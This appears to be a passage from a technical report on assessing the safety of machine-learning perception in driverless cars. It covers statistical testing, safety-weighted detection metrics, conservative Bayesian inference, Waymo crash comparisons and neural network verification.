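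One example claim about the braking function was that the detector misses at most 2 pedestrians in 100. A test with 10 misses in 1,000 supports this claim because the whole interval lies below 2%. With 12 misses, the observed rate is still only 1.2%, but the upper end of the interval rises to 2.1%, so the test does not support the claim. Far stricter limits need much larger tests or other kinds of evidence. Even if the detector missed none of 1,000 pedestrians, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.37%, which is hundreds of times the limit of 1 in 100,000 derived earlier.

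Small differences between detectors are often due to chance. If a second detector misses 15 of the 1,000 pedestrians, its interval runs from 0.8% to 2.5% and overlaps heavily with the first detector's. Engineers can compare the detectors more precisely by looking only at the pedestrians on whom they disagree. Suppose the second detector misses the same 10 as the first and 5 more. All 5 disagreements then favour the first detector, but two equally good detectors would produce a split this one-sided by chance 1 time in 16.

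These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 cases are really ten images each of 100 people, and all ten misses are of the same person, the result is closer to 1 miss in 100, and the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. No interval accounts for wrong labels or for test images that differ from the operational profile.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

All the scores described so far treat every miss as equally bad. A detector's score drops as much when it misses a parked car 80 metres behind the vehicle as when it misses a child just in front of it. Researchers have proposed many ways to weight errors by the harm they could cause.

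The simplest weight is distance. Schreier and colleagues tested a version of AP that weights each object by the inverse of its distance from the car. A weight based on time can also take speed into account. Time to collision, which dates from 1972, is the time until two road users collide if they keep the same speed and direction. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises such measures because they need a threshold to separate critical objects from the rest and count only objects on a collision course. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no time to collision until they step out.

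Gamerdinger and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They convert time to collision into a criticality between 0 and 1:

criticality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 × (time to collision − 2.5 seconds)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. They add a similar formula for near misses. They also treat any pedestrian within the distance that person could cover in 4 seconds (5 to 6 metres at walking pace) as fully critical, because pedestrians can change direction suddenly. They then multiply criticality by the likely severity of a collision, estimated from accident data. In the final score, the worst missed object counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts 4 times as much.

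In one simulated scene, the car approaches a junction and the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left that is about to hit it. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles. Because the researchers used a statistical model of a detector to produce such misses on demand, the scene shows that the two scores can diverge, but not how often they do for real networks. The multipliers of 16 and 4 are design choices. An earlier score from the same group, described in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), is harsher because it multiplies the score for a frame by zero when a missed object would probably lead to a fatal collision.

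The direction of an error also matters, because a car brakes early if its detector places a vehicle too close but may brake too late if the detector places it too far away. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) defines a "planning-aware" AP to account for this. A box does not count as a match if its nearest surface is more than half a metre farther away than the real one, and the score leaves out hidden objects. The paper also defines a "latency-aware" AP, which compares each box with the object's position when the network finishes its calculation.

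They applied both scores to six detectors on the nuScenes data, and the ranking changed:

| Detector | mAP | Latency-aware mAP | Planning-aware mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | **68.4** | 49.2 | 26.0 |
| TransFusion-L | 64.3 | 53.6 | 27.0 |
| L-HPO (the researchers' own) | 57.7 | **55.1** | 36.6 |
| CenterPoint | 56.3 | 46.7 | **36.9** |
| BEVFormer | 41.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| PointPillars | 39.0 | 38.0 | 8.4 |

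BEVFusion, which combines cameras with laser scanning (lidar), ranks first on ordinary mAP but fourth on the planning-aware version, while CenterPoint goes from fourth to first. The latency-aware ranking depends on the computer as well as the network. When software speeds up the calculations on the same graphics card, BEVFusion's latency-aware score rises from 49.2 to 68.0, the highest of the four detectors tested that way.

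Tanaka and colleagues tested the planning-aware score by shifting the true positions of objects and letting driving software plan from the shifted positions in a simulator. They did not test whether CenterPoint leads to safer driving than BEVFusion. Moving objects within 20 metres of the car 0.6 metres closer left the simulator's driving score almost unchanged, at 0.94 compared with 0.93 for the true positions. Moving them 0.6 metres farther away reduced it to 0.86. Ordinary mAP was about 83 in both cases, whereas planning-aware mAP was 77 when the objects were moved closer and 25 when they were moved farther away, so it reflected a danger that ordinary mAP missed. But when the researchers shifted only the objects beyond 20 metres, again away from the car, planning-aware mAP also fell to 25 and the driving score hardly changed. The planning-aware score seems to penalise harmless errors at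 long range as heavily as dangerous ones nearby.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, compared a lidar detector on a car with one that also used roadside lidar at the junction. The extra sensors raised ordinary mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. They raised a version of mAP that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away.

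### Which scores predict collisions

Another approach is to run the planning software once with the detector's output and once with the true positions, and measure how much the plan changes. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), people's judgements agreed with a score of this kind significantly more often than with existing detection scores. However, agreement with people's judgements is only indirect evidence about safety.

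Schreier and colleagues tested the link to collisions directly. They trained eight types of detector, saved each at two stages of training and put all 16 versions into the same simulated car. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relationship. AP weighted by inverse distance had the highest correlation, at 0.96, compared with 0.90 for ordinary AP and 0.77 for the average change in the planned path.

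Liao and colleagues report a much weaker result for ordinary mAP, which had a correlation of 0.70 with collisions in their earlier simulations. Their safety-oriented score checks whether each box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. Combined with a standard detection score, it reached a correlation of 0.93. The two studies used different detectors and simulations, and Schreier and colleagues warn that their results come from a single planner. To rely on one of these scores, a developer would have to repeat the comparison with the planner in the actual car. Schreier and colleagues took three days to simulate one detector and about four minutes to calculate its scores, so a score that tracks collisions saves a lot of time.

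### Right once and right every time

Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across cases. A component that is right 97% of the time may fail on the same 3% of cases every time, or it may have a 3% chance of failing on any case. If each case comes up four times, the first component gets 97% of cases right on all four attempts, while the second gets 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 language models, many of which can also interpret images. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the five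 models' average fell to 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses and these figures are not failure rates in use. The scoring method is still useful for critical systems. Engineers could group test images into families, such as one pedestrian seen from slightly different angles, and measure the share of families in which a detector finds the person in every image. The images need to vary because repeating the same one would reveal nothing about a detector with fixed parameters.

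### The system and the person using it

A component's score can fall while the system improves, so a developer who selects components by that score alone may reject the safer system. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a network that produces a driving plan from camera images, to give more weight to errors on the near side of an object. Its standard detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of its plans that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

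Many systems also include a person. Siebert and colleagues distinguish the quality of a trained model from the quality of the surrounding system and its environment, which includes the users. Their example is a purchase-order classifier at Fujitsu. A monitoring system and a set of expert rules catch and correct wrong categories, so the accounts department's final error rate depends on those as well as on the classifier.

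Suppose a car warns its driver about hazards instead of braking by itself. Without help, the driver would notice 80 hazards out of 100. An old detector finds 90, including 15 of the 20 that the driver would miss. If the driver heeds every warning, the two together catch 95. A new detector finds 95, but the five it misses are all hazards that the driver would miss too. Together they still catch 95, because the new detector improved only on hazards that the driver would have noticed anyway.

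A detector that finds more hazards can even make the outcome worse if people change their behaviour. Suppose the old detector finds 90% of hazards. The driver responds to 95% of its warnings and, still watching the road, notices 70% of the hazards it misses. Together they handle 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 92.5% of hazards. The new detector finds 95% but gives more false alarms, so the driver responds to only 90% of its warnings. The driver has also come to rely on it and notices only 30% of the hazards it misses. Together they now handle 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87%.

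These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to measure the actual values with drivers who have had time to get used to the warnings. Counting collisions alone is not enough either, because a car that barely moves will have very few. Schreier and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their simulations, where weighting AP by inverse distance made it better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the overall driving score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes.

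## Estimating reliability from tests and field experience

A reliability claim is a prediction about cases that engineers have not yet seen. Test scores can support it statistically if the test cases are a representative sample of what the system will meet in service. The same reasoning applies to field experience, such as the miles a fleet of vehicles has already driven.

### Two failure probabilities

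The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. It suits protection systems that rarely have to act, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For the braking function, a demand is an encounter in which the car must brake for someone. With 10 demands an hour, a probability of 1 in 10 million per demand gives an average of one failure per million hours.

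The counterpart for a classifier is the probability of misclassification per random input, which Dong and colleagues abbreviate to pmi. It adds up the failures over the whole operational profile:

pmi = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

Here *x* runs over all possible inputs, *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *Op*(*x*) is the probability density of *x* in the operational profile. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so *I*(*x*) is not random. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that software fails systematically, and that the probability describes how often an input arrives that activates a fault. Suppose a detector misses every wheelchair user at night and nobody else. If 1 encounter in 5,000 is with a wheelchair user at night,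 the pmi is 1 in 5,000.

Nobody can calculate the integral directly, because *I*(*x*) is known only for inputs that someone has tried. Engineers can estimate the integral from random tests or by combining the profile with evidence about robustness.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose engineers want to claim that the failure probability is at most *p*, and all of their *n* random tests pass. If the true probability were exactly *p*, each test would pass with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* would pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a higher failure probability, a clean run would be even less likely. The engineers can claim *p* with 95% confidence if such a run would happen at most 5% of the time:

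(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Claimed limit | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

By this rule, 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3%. The two-sided interval given earlier for no misses in 1,000 had a higher upper limit, 0.37%, because it allowed only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

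Here, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

A claim can still be supported if some tests fail, but it takes more tests. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss fewer than 2 stop signs in 1,000. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149, so the observed miss rate must be below 0.15% to support a claim of 0.2%.

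The detector in the braking example is allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. Testing it against this limit takes 300,000 encounters without a miss. At 10 encounters an hour, that is 30,000 hours, which 100 test cars could drive in 38 eight-hour days. Testing the whole braking function against its target of one harmful event per million hours would take 3 million hours. The detector needs less driving because its limit assumes that the radar catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians the detector misses, but this assumption also needs evidence. About 300 detector misses, all caught by the radar, would support it. A detector that only just meets its limit takes 30 million encounters, or 3 million hours, to produce that many misses. Dividing the target between the two sensors therefore reduces the amount of driving only if engineers can stage realistic misses on a test track.

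### What has to be true of the tests

The calculation assumes that tests are drawn at random from the true operational profile. Kläs and colleagues allow for inputs from outside the intended scope by assuming that the component fails on all of them. In their example, a car built for German roads may cross into France, or the design of stop signs may change. If 5 inputs in 10,000 come from outside the scope, the limit for the test tightens from 0.2% to 0.15%. They expect the share of out-of-scope inputs to grow over time, so a test result supports a weaker reliability claim as it ages.

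Outcomes must also be independent, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers approximately true at best for successive decisions on the same drive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the effect of an assessor's doubt that successive miles are independent. More failures required more testing, and consecutive failures required more still. Yet confidence could eventually approach 100% after some failures, whereas a record with no failures leaves open the possibility that outcomes repeat each other, in which case a million good miles would provide little more evidence than the first few.

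Reliability estimates also depend on judging each test correctly. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that was right. If it makes the car brake, a safe stop does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, so the verdict depends on how good the simulation is. If the judging method misses one failure in three, a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,500 apparently failure-free tests instead of 3,000.

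Logs can also lack detail. They may record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative.

Finally, the system must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Taken strictly, retraining a network resets the test count to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers must rule out effects that build up over time, such as accumulated internal state and exposure to attackers.

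### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this life at 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be at most about one per billion hours.

The rule of 3 ÷ *p* requires 3 billion hours of testing without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker criterion, but it still requires an infeasible amount of testing. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. This follows from treating all failure probabilities as equally likely at the start. The chance of *m* more successes after *n* successes is then (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1), or about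 one half when *m* equals *n*. A 50% chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than 100 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in the early 1990s, as did Littlewood and Strigini. Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) recounts their example, in which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, showing that they are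 safer would take about 5 billion miles of driving.

Aircraft do achieve such low failure rates, but engineers who understand the design already have reason to believe that the system contains few or no faults, so testing only has to add to that belief.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian estimation can combine such a belief with test results. Engineers express their belief about the failure probability before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with Bayes' theorem. The updated distribution gives the probability that the system meets the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the required number of clean tests differs by just one from the earlier calculation.

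A more informative prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but nobody can justify a full prior distribution. An engineer may have good reason to be 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Choosing a convenient distribution that fits this belief adds assumptions the engineer never made, and when the tests contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the belief that the engineer can defend. It considers every prior consistent with that belief and takes the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

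Suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing (θ = 0.9) that a detector's miss probability is at most 1 in 10,000 (ε). They want to claim a limit of 1 in 1,000 (*p*). The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, the worst value it allows. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, where the detector is unacceptable but hardest to expose by testing. After *n* clean tests:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

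With *n* = 830, the first term is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and the second is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044, so the confidence is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044) = 95%. The prior belief has reduced the number of tests from 2,995 to 830. A weak belief increases the number, to 3,270 for engineers who start with 50% confidence and 5,710 for those who start with 10%. No amount of testing supports a limit below ε, because the engineers' stated belief does not favour any value lower than that.

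Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. For a company aiming to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers, they asked how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as humans. The answer falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the company has reached its goal, but rises to 476 million with 10%.

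With one death, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while CBI with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior assumes that a good car is almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

Zhao and colleagues also allow a new version to get credit for the previous version's record. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers are confident that version B is no worse. If they are certain, B inherits the whole record and needs no further testing to support the same claim. With 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. With 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed. B can need more miles than A because A's assessment started from a strong belief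 that the company had reached its goal, while B's relies on the weaker belief that B is no worse than A.

The same calculation applies to a move to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9%, and assumes 90% confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 90%. The benefit has levelled off by then, because experience in the old conditions cannot remove the doubt about whether the new ones are more dangerous.

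### Bootstrapping from early to later service

An aircraft type might make 100 million flights in its lifetime but only 1,000 test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the experience supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach, called bootstrapping, as a way to contain risk while a new type of system, such as a self-driving car, gradually enters service.

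In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby that uses round numbers, a fleet that will run for a billion hours in its lifetime may run for only 100,000 in its first year. They judge that, with strong prior confidence and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support the first year of operation.

The algebra shows where the assurance comes from. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail, and know nothing about the other 5%. If *q* is the hourly failure probability of a faulty system, the chance of 100,000 clean hours after 10,000 clean hours of testing is:

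[0.95 + 0.05(1 − *q*)¹¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰] ÷ [0.95 + 0.05(1 − *q*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰]

In the worst case, *q* is about 1 in 40,000 and the chance of surviving the period is 96.4%, compared with 9% for a system about which nobody knew anything. Most of the 96.4% comes from the prior, because a system that is 95% likely to be free of faults has at least a 95% chance of surviving any period. The tests add only 1.4 percentage points in this case.

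Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience because, without independent grounds for believing the system is safe, early road users are part of the experiment meant to establish its safety. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start and that good experience lowers the estimate further.

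They also expect operators to report and investigate every significant failure, as airlines do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

### Whether a learned component can have such a prior

The reply to Koopman depends on prior confidence, which is hard to obtain for a neural network because engineers cannot understand its design the way they understand the design of flight software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also states that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults.

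Bootstrapping eventually stops working unless there is a real possibility that the component will never fail. Suppose assessors are only 95% confident that a component fails at most once in a million hours on average. After 10,000 hours of testing without failure, the chance of another 100,000 without failure is at least 87%, which may be acceptable if a failure is not catastrophic. But a growing fleet accumulates more operating hours, and a component that fails once in a million hours on average has only a 37% chance of getting through the next million without failure.

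Zhao and colleagues base the prior on a different part of the system. A car may have a separate safety channel that only has to bring it to a stop. If this channel is simple and contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They can then base their confidence in it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This approach is reasonable, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many safety channels themselves need machine learning to perceive other vehicles. Dong and colleagues propose using robustness evidence as a source of prior knowledge about the network itself.

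Engineers have the strongest priors for conventional guards, and these priors support claims about the whole system. For the network alone, engineers can use random testing to justify modest limits on its failure rate, but they still cannot justify the very low failure rates that aviation requires.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Field data on driverless cars has grown quickly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons by Kusano and colleagues for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which covered 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports these rates of crashes per million miles:

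| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated here from Waymo's rounded figures, using an exact Poisson interval for its crashes. The human benchmark is treated as exact because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so uncertainty in their crash count matters little. The figures imply 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8.

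Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weighted the human rates by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

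For injury crashes, Waymo also raised the human rate, because US government researchers estimate that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. The estimate is national, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo's figure of 841 injury crashes avoided is an estimate from the same benchmark. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives it as 841 injuries, but the estimate is of crashes in which at least one person was hurt.

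An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also finds a large reduction. The researchers read the reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The researchers warn that reading every report by hand will become impractical as the fleets grow.

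The comparison has other weaknesses. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, so fewer people were in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the vehicle, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. The article also reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, based on very few miles. Waymo's newer figures show reductions in injury crashes of 90% in San Francisco and 84% in Austin, but they measure a different outcome over a longer period.

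The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its insurance claims with those for recent models and for all cars. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for the recent models and 92% lower than for all cars, so car age explains little of the difference. No comparable mileage data exists for sober, attentive drivers.

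Waymo adds together miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware, so the total describes the service's past record better than the reliability of the current version. To apply the record to a new release, an assessor needs reason to believe that the release is no worse, as in the calculation by Zhao and colleagues. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a separate safety case rather than the crash comparison.

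### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, the chance of no deaths over that distance would be 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance of one death or fewer would be 21%. Koopman similarly estimates that it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

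The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and rural roads. A proper comparison needs a local benchmark for vehicles involved in fatal crashes, whoever was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026 in which a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Under the rules Waymo uses for its other categories, a fatal crash counts if anything hits its vehicle, so a case like this would count. The benchmark must therefore include human-driven vehicles involved in crashes in the same way.

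The figure for serious injuries includes deaths, but they are a small part of it, so a fleet could greatly reduce serious injuries without reducing deaths as much. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful supporting evidence, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had, not new kinds that the software might cause.

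Matching human drivers may also be too low a target. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's annual road deaths from 3,200 to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining deaths. They consider it plausible that the target could be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. By the same calculation, a target of 100 times better would require about 27 billion miles without a death, roughly 100 times what Waymo has driven.

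## Using robustness tests to estimate a failure probability

Engineers can test a classifier on thousands of slightly altered copies of a labelled image to learn how it behaves on similar inputs. The copies need no new labels as long as the alterations are too small to change the right answer, so this approach could get more evidence from scarce labels. Dong and colleagues use such evidence to estimate the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which they need for a reliability claim. On most of their own examples, however, the method gives failure probabilities well below the error rates they measured.

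### Two definitions of robustness

Both definitions start from an input and a distance, ε. For images, researchers usually measure this distance as the largest change in any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 255, a distance of 2/255 means each value can change by at most two steps up or down.

In the yes-or-no definition, a classifier is robust at an input if it gives the same label to every other input within ε. One exception, called an adversarial example, makes the answer no. The probabilistic definition measures how likely the classifier is to give a particular label *y* to an input from the region η around the original:

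R(η, *y*) = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x* | η) d*x*, over all *x* in η

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gives *x* the label *y* and 0 otherwise. *Op*(*x* | η) is the operational profile within the region, which describes how likely each altered version is given that an input falls there.

Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a million of the altered copies of an image. The classifier fails the first test, which requires it to label every copy correctly, but scores 0.999999 on the second, which measures the proportion it labels correctly. The failure matters if an attacker can search for that one copy, but sensor noise would rarely produce it. Dong and colleagues prefer the second, probabilistic test because every real application tolerates some risk, and hardly any network could be robust to all alterations of all inputs.

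### Proofs and attacks

Formal verification tries to prove the yes-or-no property. A verifier takes the range of values each input can have within ε and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every neuron's output. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no adversarial example exists within ε.

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. For example, if *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, simple interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. Splitting the range of *x* at 0.5 and calculating each half separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. The best verifiers use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic gives and split repeatedly, but the number of pieces can grow until the verifier runs out of time.

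An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and trims any change larger than ε. Another attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

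Dong and colleagues tried three methods on single images: a verifier, DeepFool and random sampling. For one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ordinary network, DeepFool found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.0189, and they estimated from random samples that the network misclassified 42% of the allowed region. For a network trained to resist attacks, DeepFool found no change smaller than 0.2145 that caused an error, which is well outside the region, and the estimated probability of an error was about 2 in 10²². The verifier could not prove that either network was robust, so its results did not distinguish between them.

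### How far verification scales

An annual competition measures progress in verification. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The 94% does not indicate the success rate on an arbitrary network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the questions and often remove the easy ones. The table shows the winner's results on six of the benchmarks.

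| Task | Network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | Up to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
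| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet more than a third of their questions went unresolved because their calculations are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

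The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for a critical system. Although two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases drawn from randomly chosen images, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 80% of them.

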